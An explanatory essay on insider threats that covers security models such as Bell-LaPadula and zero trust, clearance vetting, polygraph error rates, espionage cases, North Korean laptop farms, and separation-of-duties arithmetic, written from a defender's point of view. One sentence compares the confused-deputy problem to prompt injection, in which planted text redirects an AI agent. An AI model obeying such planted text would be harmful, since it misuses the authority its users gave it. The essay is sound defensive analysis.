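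Engineers also call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the security policy, meaning the rules the system is supposed to enforce, even if the component doesn't deserve confidence. A badly made lock is trusted in this sense if burglars can walk in when it breaks. Lampson uses the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, software and setup that a system's security depends on, where setup includes passwords and lists of permissions. His definition leaves out people, but an administrator who edits the permissions can also break the policy. The administrator is therefore trusted in the engineers' sense, whether or not his employer thinks he is honest.

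Lampson writes that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way to break into a system, but he treats human security as outside the scope of his paper.

### Bell-LaPadula

The best-known formal model of a secure computer is unusually clear about what should not be trusted. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed it for the US Air Force, which was worried about the security of computers that many people used at once. They reported the first results in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973).

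Sharing computers created a danger that did not exist with paper. In *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, Landwehr (1981) explains that a program, unlike a pencil, can leak a secret document without the user's cooperation. The program's author may have written it to show the document to a cleared user while secretly saving a second copy where the author can read it. A program that does something useful while secretly leaking data is called a Trojan horse.

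In the model, every file has a level. The level consists of a sensitivity (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments, such as NUCLEAR, which may be empty. Users have levels too, which come from their clearances. One level is at least as high as another if its sensitivity is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

$$(a, C) \ge (b, D) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad a \ge b \ \text{ and } \ C \supseteq D$$

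Someone cleared for top secret but not for NUCLEAR therefore cannot read a file marked "secret, NUCLEAR".

A program runs at a current level no higher than its user's clearance, and it has to obey two rules. It may read only files at or below its current level ("no read up"), and it may write only to files at or above that level ("no write down"). If it reads from file A and writes to file B, then

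$$\text{level}(A) \le \text{current level} \le \text{level}(B)$$

and so the data cannot end up in a lower file than it came from, whatever the program's author intended. This works only if the current level stays put. Purdue University's *The Bell LaPadula Model*, a set of lecture slides, describes a program that reads a secret at a high level, drops to a low one and writes the secret out, obeying both rules at every step. One remedy is to forbid a program from dropping below the highest level it has read.

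Cryptosmith's 2005 essay *MLS Introduction* describes how the rules stop an attack. An attacker hides a macro (a small program inside a document) in a confidential file and asks a colleague with a top secret clearance to look at it. The macro tries to copy the colleague's top secret files into the attacker's confidential ones. If the colleague opens the document at the top secret level, the rule against writing to a lower level blocks the copy. If she opens it at the confidential level, the macro cannot read her top secret files.

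Cryptosmith defends the rule against writing data down to a lower classification level on the grounds that even a loyal user can run a Trojan horse. This answers the objection that people with top secret clearances can be relied on not to leak, and would be committing a crime if they did, but it doesn't question their loyalty. Purdue's slides state that the rule applies to programs, and that users "must be trusted" not to disclose secrets outside the computer. A hostile user can read a top secret page on the screen and copy it into a notebook or repeat it to someone. Landwehr concedes this but thinks that preventing the user from passing on the document itself is still a significant barrier. He is right, since copying 4,000 personnel files by hand would be impractical.

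The Bell-LaPadula model takes each clearance as given. Investigators decide how far a person can be trusted, and the computer applies its access rules based on that decision. The model's central theorem states that a system that starts in a secure state and makes only moves that preserve security will always be in a secure state. The theorem holds even if the investigators misjudged someone, so it would have held on a computer used by Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union while holding a clearance.

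Real offices also have to write down sometimes, for example when someone removes the sensitive parts of a secret report and issues the rest as unclassified. The model allows this by exempting "trusted subjects", programs that designers rely on not to compromise security even when they break the rule. Landwehr complains that the model gives little guidance on which programs deserve the exemption. He thinks its main fault is that it forbids many safe operations, which leaves designers to choose between a system that can do very little and one that relies heavily on exempt programs. A hostile insider who controls an exempt program can bypass the rule against writing down.

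### Anderson's three abusers

Computer specialists had noticed the problem of disloyal users by 1980. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's report on how a client could make better use of its audit records, warns that in many installations internal penetration is more frequent than external penetration. Insiders have already overcome the main obstacle, which is gaining access to the computer. The report describes three kinds of internal abuser, starting with the easiest to detect.

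- The masquerader uses somebody else's name and password. He may be an employee or an outsider who has got in, and as far as the computer is concerned he is the person whose password he has. But his activity comes on top of that person's normal work, so the account may show odd hours or unusual amounts of data.
- The legitimate user misuses access that is really his. Anderson's report calls this misfeasance, and later textbooks call the person a misfeasor. There may be no extra activity to notice. A large theft ought to show up, but the report accepts that nobody will ever detect a user who prints Snoopy calendars or takes two more records than he needs.
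- The clandestine user has supervisory control of the machine, or can seize it, and can work below the level at which the system keeps records or stop it from recording him. The report calls him "the little man who isn't there".

Against the clandestine user, the report suggests continually comparing the operating system with a clean reference copy. It also suggests keeping separate records at several points in a network, so that he would have to subvert all of them. For the other two, it proposes working out what is normal for each user and looking for departures from that, an idea that grew into anomaly detection.

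The report also predicted that better access controls would make audit records more important. Once a system reliably refuses unauthorised requests, the records become "virtually the only method" of finding actions that are authorised but excessive. Yet most of the client's audit reports went to its data processing staff, some of whom could access the data directly without the application logging it.

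It made sense for computer security to give outsiders more attention as circumstances changed, though the field did not forget the risk from authorised users. Lampson recalls that a computer system once had a few dozen users at most, all from the same organisation. By the time he was writing, half a billion people were on the Internet, and any of them could try to break in.

### The confused deputy

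A system can check every permission correctly and still allow something it should prevent, because programs often act for someone else. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true from the late 1970s at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and Tymshare had altered it to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. The statistics file was also in SYSX, so the company gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file a customer named. One customer named the SYSX file that held Tymshare's billing records. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced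 the billing records.

The operating system had applied its rule correctly, but it had checked the compiler's permissions rather than the customer's. The compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file.

Hardy finds a fault in each of the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing customers' output in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to put it there. Barring it only from the billing file would require another change whenever somebody added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried a command that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy instead proposes capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer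 with no right to the billing records has no capability for them to give. The compiler uses a separate capability for the statistics.

The compiler was in much the same position as the employee who sends files to a caller posing as the payroll contractor. Prompt injection, which uses planted text to redirect an AI agent, can exploit the same confusion over whose authority is in use. Capabilities are a good defence against attackers using someone else's authority in this way, but they do not stop users from abusing their own.

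### Zero trust

Many companies used to assume that anyone already inside their network belonged there. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations instead assume an attacker is already present. They should not treat an account or device's network location, or the company's ownership of it, as a reason to trust it, and they should give each one access only to what it needs. John Kindervag coined the name "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester, but the idea is older, and the US Defense Department had already worked on a similar design called "black core".

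A later guide, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), lists what the system checks for each request: the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, and the sensitivity of the requested resource. If these satisfy the organisation's policy, the system opens a secure session and keeps assessing the risk throughout.

Zero trust improves defence against outsiders. Beebe and Chang expected hackers to go on exploiting manipulated insiders until such designs became normal. But everything on NIST's list helps to establish that the right person is using a healthy machine for something their role allows, and a hostile insider can meet all of those conditions. Rose and colleagues list insiders and stolen credentials among the remaining threats. SecurityWeek explains that zero trust can at least contain an insider by preventing movement into other parts of the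 network, and that requiring a second proof of identity would reduce the remaining risk. The second proof should help a good deal against someone using a stolen password, but hardly at all against an insider using their own account.

The first threat to zero trust that Rose and colleagues list is subversion of the process that decides on access requests. Whoever administers that process can let himself or anyone else in. Zero trust has therefore made this administrator more trusted, in the engineers' sense, than most administrators were before.

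### An administrator copies his own database

Suppose a hospital's database administrator decides to sell its patient records. His job includes copying the whole database every night as a backup. One night he makes a second copy on a portable drive and takes it home.

When an authorised user misuses his access to copy a database, the guard in Lampson's access control model authenticates him and confirms that he is allowed to copy it. The resulting log entry looks much like the previous night's. In Anderson's terms he is a legitimate user committing misfeasance, but if he also runs the logging system, he can delete the entry and become a clandestine user.

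Bell-LaPadula would do a little better. If the hospital labelled its records and drives, the rule against writing down would stop him from copying the records to a drive with a lower label. He could still use a drive with the correct label, though, and the model has no rule against carrying that drive out to the car park. The rule against writing down might not even apply to him. Software that restores backups has to write files at every level, so a designer would be tempted to exempt it from the rule by making it a trusted subject.

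Capabilities would prevent a receptionist from tricking the backup program into copying records she has no right to see, but the administrator can copy them without tricking it. A zero trust system would probably block a thief using the administrator's stolen password on an unknown laptop, and it could keep the administrator himself out of the payroll system. It would still let him into the patient database, because he is who he claims to be, his role permits it, and his computer is in good order.

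To stop an authorised user from copying data out, a hospital would have to limit what he can do alone, through least privilege or separation of duties, or notice that one of his copies had gone to an unfamiliar drive.

### How common insider incidents are

Designers who assume that users are loyal can point out that most of them are, and that most breaches have other causes. The most cited breach figures come from Verizon, the American telecoms company, which collects cases from many organisations every year. According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, the latest collection contains more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025.

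People often confuse two of Verizon's measures. "Internal actors" covers every breach in which someone inside the organisation played a part, even by accident. "Privilege misuse" covers only breaches that come mainly from unapproved or malicious use of legitimate access. The table combines the shares in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) with internal actor figures from SpyCloud for the last two editions and from ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* for 2024.

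| Edition | Internal actors | Privilege misuse | Miscellaneous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | 8% | 25% |
| 2025 | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| 2026 | 12% | 3% | 8% |

Misuse and errors together come to 33%, 19% and 11% in the three editions, close to the internal actor figure each time. The categories don't match exactly, but most of the insiders in these breaches seem to have made a mistake. Even the 3% doesn't measure spying alone, because it includes people who stole customer data for money or looked up records out of curiosity.

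The fall from 35% to 12% is harder to interpret. Employees can't have become three times as careful in two years. Over the same period, the share of breaches that Verizon classes as system intrusion, mostly the work of outside hackers, rose from 36% to 61%, which necessarily lowered the combined share of all other breaches. And 3% of 22,000 breaches is still about 660 cases.

Verizon's figures also include only breaches that somebody discovered and confirmed. Verizon defines a data breach as an incident in which unauthorised individuals gain access to sensitive, protected or confidential data. The hospital's administrator was authorised, so the definition, read literally, does not cover his theft until a buyer has the drive, and by then the hospital may still not know that anything is missing. A spy who reads only what he is cleared to read, and passes it on from memory, may never appear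 in such statistics. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many spies there are, though they are a reasonable guide to what an ordinary company should spend its money on.

Treating authorised users with suspicion also slows their work. If extra approvals take each of 10,000 employees ten minutes a day, the organisation loses about 1,670 hours a day, the work of more than 200 people. Lampson argues that users put up with weak security because strong security gets in their way and the danger has usually been small. People complain at once when too little access stops their work, but nobody notices too much access until an audit or an attack. This is a good explanation of why users end up with more access than they need. It also means that users keep some of their access only because nobody has removed it.

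Lampson thinks sensible organisations weigh the cost of protection against the likely loss and leave much of the deterrence to the police. That suits a bank or a grocery chain quite well. The employer knows where a dishonest clerk lives, a court can send him to prison, and insurance may cover the money. But Lampson notes that the stakes are much higher in national security and that no police or courts are available to punish the attackers. Some losses there are also irreparable. Cryptosmith gives the example of a stealth aircraft, which is no longer stealthy once the other side knows what to look for, and spending more money cannot always fix that. An intelligence service could have a lower rate of insider incidents than the grocery chain and still have far more to fear from them, since Ames alone contributed heavily to the CIA's loss of most of its spies in Moscow.

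## Screening people before and after they are trusted

Bell and LaPadula's model relies on clearances that have already been granted, and a zero trust system relies on roles that have already been assigned. Someone must first decide whether a person deserves either, through vetting, which means checking the person's background and conduct before and during trusted employment. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the investigating for most of the US government. It carries out around two million background investigations a year, according to Czyz (2026) in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress on behalf of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The practice is old and expensive, but Martin and Mercer point out that many personnel security customs have little empirical evidence behind them.

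### From questionnaire to clearance

An applicant for a security clearance first fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The form reveals only what he admits or what somebody can check. It also puts his answers on record, and a deliberate lie is a crime and a reason to refuse him. James Clark, who had been spying for ten years, still lied when he applied for a clearance as a government contractor in 1986. He hid two decades in radical and Communist groups and got the clearance.

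Investigators then compare the applicant's answers with police, court, credit, employment and school records. For higher clearances, they also interview people who know the applicant. These checks work well for finding a conviction, an unpaid loan or a fake degree, but poorly for finding a meeting that only the applicant and a foreign intelligence officer know about.

Finally, an adjudicator reads the file and decides. US adjudicators work from 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, money, alcohol, drugs, crime, sexual behaviour, mental health, personal conduct, outside activities, past security violations and misuse of computers. An applicant with a problem in one of these areas can still pass, depending on how serious it was, how long ago it happened and whether they have dealt with it. Someone repaying an old debt, for example, may well pass. The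 guidelines are about reliability and judgement, and an applicant who lives an orderly life but hides a loyalty to another country can appear to satisfy all 13.

Vetting is slow. From July to September 2025, the average case for a high-risk position took 220 days from start to finish, against a target of 75, and the investigation alone took 168, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. These figures may not be exact. The council, which runs the government's vetting reforms, also reports that GAO found 86% of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20%.

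Agencies have responded by letting people start work early. Thirteen of them issued more than 144,000 favourable preliminary decisions in 2025, which saved an average of 132 days per case. Until the full investigation is finished, the employer relies on a few quick record checks, though the council says early starts do not lower standards.

### When spies turn

Most Americans who have spied for another country decided to do so after applying for access to secrets, as their needs, opportunities and circumstances changed. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, examined 150 people who had spied or tried to, and very few had sought a clearance for that purpose. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reaches the same conclusion from its own collection of insider cases in *Personnel Security* (2015), a guide for employers.

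A follow-up study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covered 209 people and found that they were starting to spy later in life. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or after, 51% were at least 40, compared with 24% in each of the two earlier periods. Only 16% were in their twenties, and none was younger. Age is an imperfect measure of time since joining, because some people change jobs at 45. Still, screening someone at 25 reveals little about what they will do at 59. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, was 59 when he met a Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in Hawaii. He began an affair with her and passed her classified information. He was required to report contacts with foreigners, but when he reported her he gave a masculine version of her name.

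These studies include only people who spied or tried to, and whose cases became public. They leave out applicants whom investigators turned away and people who never applied because they expected investigators to find them out. Entry screening may therefore be part of the reason the studies found so few planned infiltrators. The data do show that screening at entry cannot deal with people who turn afterwards, who make up most of the known cases.

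The guidelines do not identify future spies either. About 80% of the 150 spies had shown at least one problem that the guidelines cover. 39% had debts that made them willing to sell secrets, and 27% were known to have used illegal drugs. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that they had no comparable figure for loyal cleared staff. If it were 20%, such problems would be four times as common among spies, and finding one in an employee would raise the chance that the employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 250.

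Reinvestigating people every few years did not solve this. Under the old system, people with Top Secret clearances were reinvestigated every five years, and those with lower clearances every ten or fifteen. At least six of the 150 went through screening while already spying. James Hall, an army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviets and East Germans, passed two reinvestigations despite living lavishly and telling conflicting stories about where the money came from. Investigators did better with David Boone, an army cryptanalyst who volunteered to the Soviets in 1988. Two years later they noticed his debts and took away his access, but nobody suspected him of spying until 1998.

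The prospect of a reinvestigation can also do harm. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, was deep in debt after his marriage failed, and in 1984 his five-year review was approaching. He expected to lose his clearance and with it his job, so he tried to sell documents on stealth technology to the Soviets, but the FBI caught him.

Some spies had no clearance to review when they began spying. Their share rose from 18% among those who started before 1980 to 43% among those who started in 1990 or later. Many worked through an accomplice who had access, and others used secrets they remembered from an earlier job.

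### Continuous vetting

Herbig and Wiskoff wanted the government to spend less effort on newcomers and more on people it already trusted. They described a system then in development that would continuously check criminal, credit and foreign travel records and order a full investigation only when a check turned something up. The government has since adopted this idea through Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of all federal vetting that began in 2018 and replaces periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. The government had enrolled everyone in national security positions by January 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). It is now enrolling staff in less sensitive jobs and is due to cover the whole workforce by September 2028.

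Computers compare the names of enrolled people with records of arrests, terrorism, suspicious financial transactions, credit, court cases and foreign travel. One source is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and reports any later arrest. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it is extending the service to more of the contractor workforce.

An alert prompts a review and is not an accusation of spying. An analyst first confirms that the alert concerns the right person, that the employer doesn't already know about the issue, and that it matters under the guidelines. If so, investigators may question the employee and gather more records before an adjudicator decides whether the employee keeps the clearance. ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts.

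The clearest gain is speed. DCSA estimates that it now discovers problem behaviour three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The three-year figure is believable because someone whose troubles began at a random point in a five-year cycle would have waited two and a half years on average for the next review, and reviews often ran late. The seven-year figure looks high, since the average wait in a ten-year cycle would be five years before any delay.

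The system produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on for every hundred people each quarter, or roughly 450 a year in an organisation of 10,000. If that organisation had ten hostile insiders and every one of them set off an alert, more than 400 alerts would still be about other people. This makes the system an inefficient way to look for spies, though most of the work may be worth doing for other reasons, since an employer would want to know, for example, that a guard has been arrested for violence.

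The records are also much more useful for detecting some kinds of spy than others. Sudden wealth might have exposed Hall, but 68% of the Americans who began spying in 1990 or later received no payment. Bishop's affair may have left no trace in any database. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba for 30 years out of conviction, mostly memorised what he read or took notes home.

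The workload has grown along with the number of people enrolled. Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. DCSA had cut the number of unfinished investigations to 98,000 by January 2026, but by midyear it had passed 152,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)*. Cases arising from continuous vetting alerts had tripled in a single quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, and the armed forces and other agencies had sent in a surge of new requests. DCSA stopped accepting requests for the old periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, so it no longer has the former system as a backup.

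The computer system meant to support all this is years late. The Defense Department planned to finish it in 2019 and now expects to finish it by the end of fiscal year 2027. The department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors by 2024, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. Czyz told Congress that the cost estimate is now reliable but the schedule still isn't, and that the reform as a whole has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

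Vetting files are also worth stealing. Intruders who broke into the government's personnel systems in 2015 compromised the records of more than 22 million people. A hostile service can use such files to learn who has access to secrets and who has debts, which is much of what a recruiter wants to know.

### The polygraph

Some agencies add a polygraph test because records cannot show what a person is hiding. An examiner asks questions while the machine measures heart rate and other bodily responses, and infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The most thorough public assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which focused on screening employees, particularly at the Energy Department's laboratories.

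Most polygraph research concerns specific incidents rather than screening. In a criminal investigation, an examiner can ask whether a suspect took a particular file home yesterday, and both know what would count as a true answer. In screening, the examiner asks whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and a loyal employee who once said slightly too much at dinner may feel that "no" is a lie. All 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four followed them with screening questions. Volunteers in a mock crime also have far less to lose than employees whose careers depend on the result.

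The council concluded from this evidence that tests about specific incidents, on people untrained in beating them, detect lies "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It expected screening to be less accurate. Fear of not being believed produces the same bodily responses as lying, and better equipment will not fully distinguish the two.

The National Research Council expressed accuracy as an index from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. The council's chapter on the measurements reports a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data. Its best-known illustration assumes a higher index, 0.90, and 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. An agency can choose how suspicious a chart has to look before the person fails, and the council calculated the results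 at two settings.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| All who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Neither setting is attractive. At the first, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but declaring everybody loyal without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time.

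An accuracy of 0.90 is also higher than the evidence supports. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of the same width, a test with the median accuracy found in laboratory studies, 0.86, would have to fail nearly 2,500 loyal employees to catch the same eight spies.

Doctors sometimes screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who test positive. The council found no such follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph. It advised agencies that insist on using the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

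A trained spy may beat the polygraph more often than these figures suggest, since people can deliberately alter every response that the machine measures. The council could not establish how well this works against an alert examiner, but hostile services evidently think it worth teaching. In 1985 Cuban intelligence gave two American recruits, Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes, practice polygraphs as part of their training in Cuba. Montes spied for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. Aldrich Ames also passed polygraphs while working for the KGB.

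Defenders of the polygraph reply that it does more than catch liars. The prospect of a test may discourage spies from applying and employees from breaking rules, and people who believe the machine works sometimes confess. The council accepted that both effects were likely, citing reports from agencies and indirect scientific evidence. The argument from confessions is stronger, because investigators can check an admission however accurate the machine is. But an admission may concern past drug use rather than espionage, and people who doubt the test have less reason to confess. Deterrence is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the spies who chose not to apply. It should work better on a frightened amateur than on a recruit who has rehearsed for the test.

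Relying on people's belief in the test is risky because managers may share that belief, treat a pass as proof of loyalty and relax other precautions. A fail can also do harm. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, who was about to be posted to Moscow, after a polygraph revealed his drug and alcohol use. The test had found a real risk, but Howard took revenge for his dismissal by selling secrets to the Soviets, and he fled to Moscow in 1985.

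The Energy Department eventually cut its polygraph screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the NSA still use the test on applicants and staff, and ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons that Top Secret applicants can wait six months to a year or longer. Limiting the test to the most sensitive jobs makes sense if those jobs attract more spies, but it does not change the test's error rates.

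### People who join under false pretences

Some spies are recruited before they enter government. Velazquez, whom the Cubans had recruited in 1983, spotted Montes at graduate school, and both women trained in Cuba before starting their government careers. Myers's Cuban recruiters told him to seek a job at the CIA or the State Department. Entry screening has occasionally stopped such recruits. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, to apply for government jobs. The authorities found him out while the CIA was still processing his application, and he went to prison for four years.

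North Korea has used the same method against ordinary companies, on a far larger scale and mainly for money. Its IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, apply for remote programming jobs under American identities they have stolen, bought or borrowed. They send invented work histories and photographs altered with AI, and sometimes have a stand-in take the video interview. Once hired, the worker asks the employer to send the company laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker operate it from abroad, so the worker appears to be an American employee logging in from home. A home with dozens of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The accomplice also receives the wages, takes a share and passes on the rest.

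A background check gives little protection against an applicant using a stolen identity, because it covers the record of the identity's real owner, which is usually clean. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired such an applicant after four video interviews and a clear background check. The company noticed when the new employee's laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it was switched on.

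Court cases give some idea of the scale. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in July 2025. The Justice Department said her scheme had used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In June 2025 the department had announced searches of suspected laptop farms across the country and charges over another scheme that had placed workers at more than 100 companies. In November 2025 it announced five guilty pleas in cases affecting more than 136 companies. Two of the five defendants had taken employers' drug tests for the overseas workers. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to the workers, received a five-year sentence in February 2026.

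Adding these numbers would give an unreliable total, because one company may appear in several cases and firms that never noticed an infiltration appear in none. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 infiltrations in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as the year before. Part of that increase must come from investigators knowing what to look for.

Most of the workers seem to have wanted a salary, and some apparently did the job well enough to keep it, but they were still hostile insiders. In the cases announced in June 2025, prosecutors said workers had taken export-controlled data from a defence contractor and more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from employers.

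Employers can make the fraud much harder by meeting new staff in person, handing them their laptops and checking their faces against their identity documents. Those checks would not have been enough to stop Minh Vong, an American citizen in Maryland who received a 15-month sentence in December 2025. Vong showed his own passport at an online interview and got a job on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised a government identity card for him. He then gave his login to a man in the Chinese city of Shenyang, who did the work. Between 2021 and 2024, 13 companies paid Vong more than $970,000 for programming that other people had done.

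## Limiting what any one trusted person can do

Vetting will always let some people like Minh Vong through, so organisations also restrict what any one person can see or do, and they apply the restrictions to everybody. For example, a bank clerk may need a colleague's signature on any large payment, however honest he is. The bank doesn't have to judge his loyalty, which polygraphs and credit checks are so poor at establishing. Counterintelligence officers, who suspect the clerk, and information security specialists, who assume he is honest, can therefore use the same rule.

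### Compartmentation and least privilege

Compartmentation means dividing secrets so that each person knows only the part their work requires. In a typical government scheme, officials pick out a set of facts that would do serious harm if they leaked, such as the identities of sources in one country. They give the set a codeword and put someone in charge of it. To get access, an employee needs a high enough clearance and a particular job that requires knowing these facts. If the person in charge agrees, the employee signs a secrecy agreement, gets a briefing and goes on the access list. The employee should be taken off the list when the job ends.

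Compartmentation limits how much one person can betray. If a service keeps 100 sources in ten compartments of ten, an officer with access to one compartment can betray only ten people. A short access list also gives investigators a small group to examine first after a leak. But every compartment must admit someone, and some jobs require access to many compartments. Aldrich Ames headed the counterintelligence branch of the CIA's Soviet division, so his job gave him a legitimate reason to read about the sources he sold.

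The equivalent in computing is least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. The standard statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which treats the military's "need-to-know" rule as one example of the principle. To apply it, an organisation lists the tasks in each job and the permissions each task needs, starts every user with no access, and adds only the listed permissions. For example, an airline reservation clerk could make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he supplies, but could not print the full passenger list. Police who wanted the list would have to ask a manager with the authority to decide.

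Giving people no access by default makes mistakes easier to find, since people soon complain when they have too little. Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why it is harder than it looks to tell who has access. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one has to check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permissions, and whether he can change who is allowed to change them. An administrator without permission to read a document may still be able to change the permissions and then read it.

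Least privilege can't take away access that a job requires. A hospital administrator who copies the patient database every night needs permission to copy it, so the hospital can only limit that access by changing the job.

### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Accountants used it to protect money long before computers. In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, applied it to computer security. They argued that companies worry more about false records than about secrecy. Their example was a purchase, which has four steps: authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording that the invoice arrived, and authorising payment. An employee who controls all four can invent a supplier and pay it for nothing. If different people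 carry out the steps, the one who pays will notice that no goods arrived.

Clark and Wilson turned this into rules for computer systems. Staff may change important records only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which records. Anyone who approves a program or edits its entries in the list may not run it. This last rule addresses the O'Hara case by preventing people from using the access they can grant.

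Clark and Wilson's rules turned out to be stricter than some businesses needed. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions. It enforced a sensible separation of duties but failed both Clark and Wilson's rules and the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers. Part of the difficulty is that separation of duties often depends on what has already happened. For example, two clerks may both be allowed to enter and approve payments, as long as neither approves a payment he entered himself. A fixed list of which programs each person may run cannot express that condition.

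The hospital's backup program could encrypt each copy with a key that a colleague in another department holds. The administrator could still run the nightly backup, but the portable drive he took home would be useless to a buyer. He could still read records on the live system unless the hospital encrypted those too. Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement separation of privilege and credit it to the computer scientist Roger Needham. Once different people hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the data.

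The two-person rule is stricter because it requires both people to be present at the same time. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone can reach a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who only knows how to check badges would not count. The rule roughly doubles the cost of the work, so most organisations keep it for a few actions they could not undo.

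### The arithmetic of a second approval

Suppose that 1 employee in 1,000 is hostile and that releasing a file takes two employees, whom a computer picks at random. If their loyalties are independent, both are hostile in one case in a million:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

That figure assumes that a loyal second person always catches a bad request. Suppose instead that the second person approves without looking 30% of the time. A hostile first person now succeeds whenever the second is hostile or inattentive:

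$$0.001 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.001) \approx 0.0003$$

The risk is about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the ideal figure and only 70% lower than with no second person. Almost all of it comes from approvers' inattention. Screening approvers so well that only 1 in 10,000 was hostile would reduce the risk by about 0.2%, whereas cutting the share of requests they approve without looking from 30% to 15% would halve it.

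Hostile people also choose their partners and tell lies. Suppose that a hostile employee manages to work with a hostile colleague 2% of the time, and that an attentive, loyal approver believes a false explanation one time in five. The approver then stops the request only by being loyal, looking, and not believing the story:

$$0.001 \times (1 - 0.98 \times 0.7 \times 0.8) \approx 0.00045$$

On these invented but not outlandish numbers, the second approval stops just over half of the attempts.

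Real conspiracies are common enough to matter. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for guarding nuclear material from failures in many industries. It cites a database in which about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies of insiders. This is a share of crimes, so it can't simply replace the 2% above, but it is far higher than one in a thousand. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to a group. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian weapons plant had tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

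Independence can also fail when both people are loyal. At the Northern Bank in Belfast, only two managers together could open the vault. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage, and the managers helped them remove £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with being a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.

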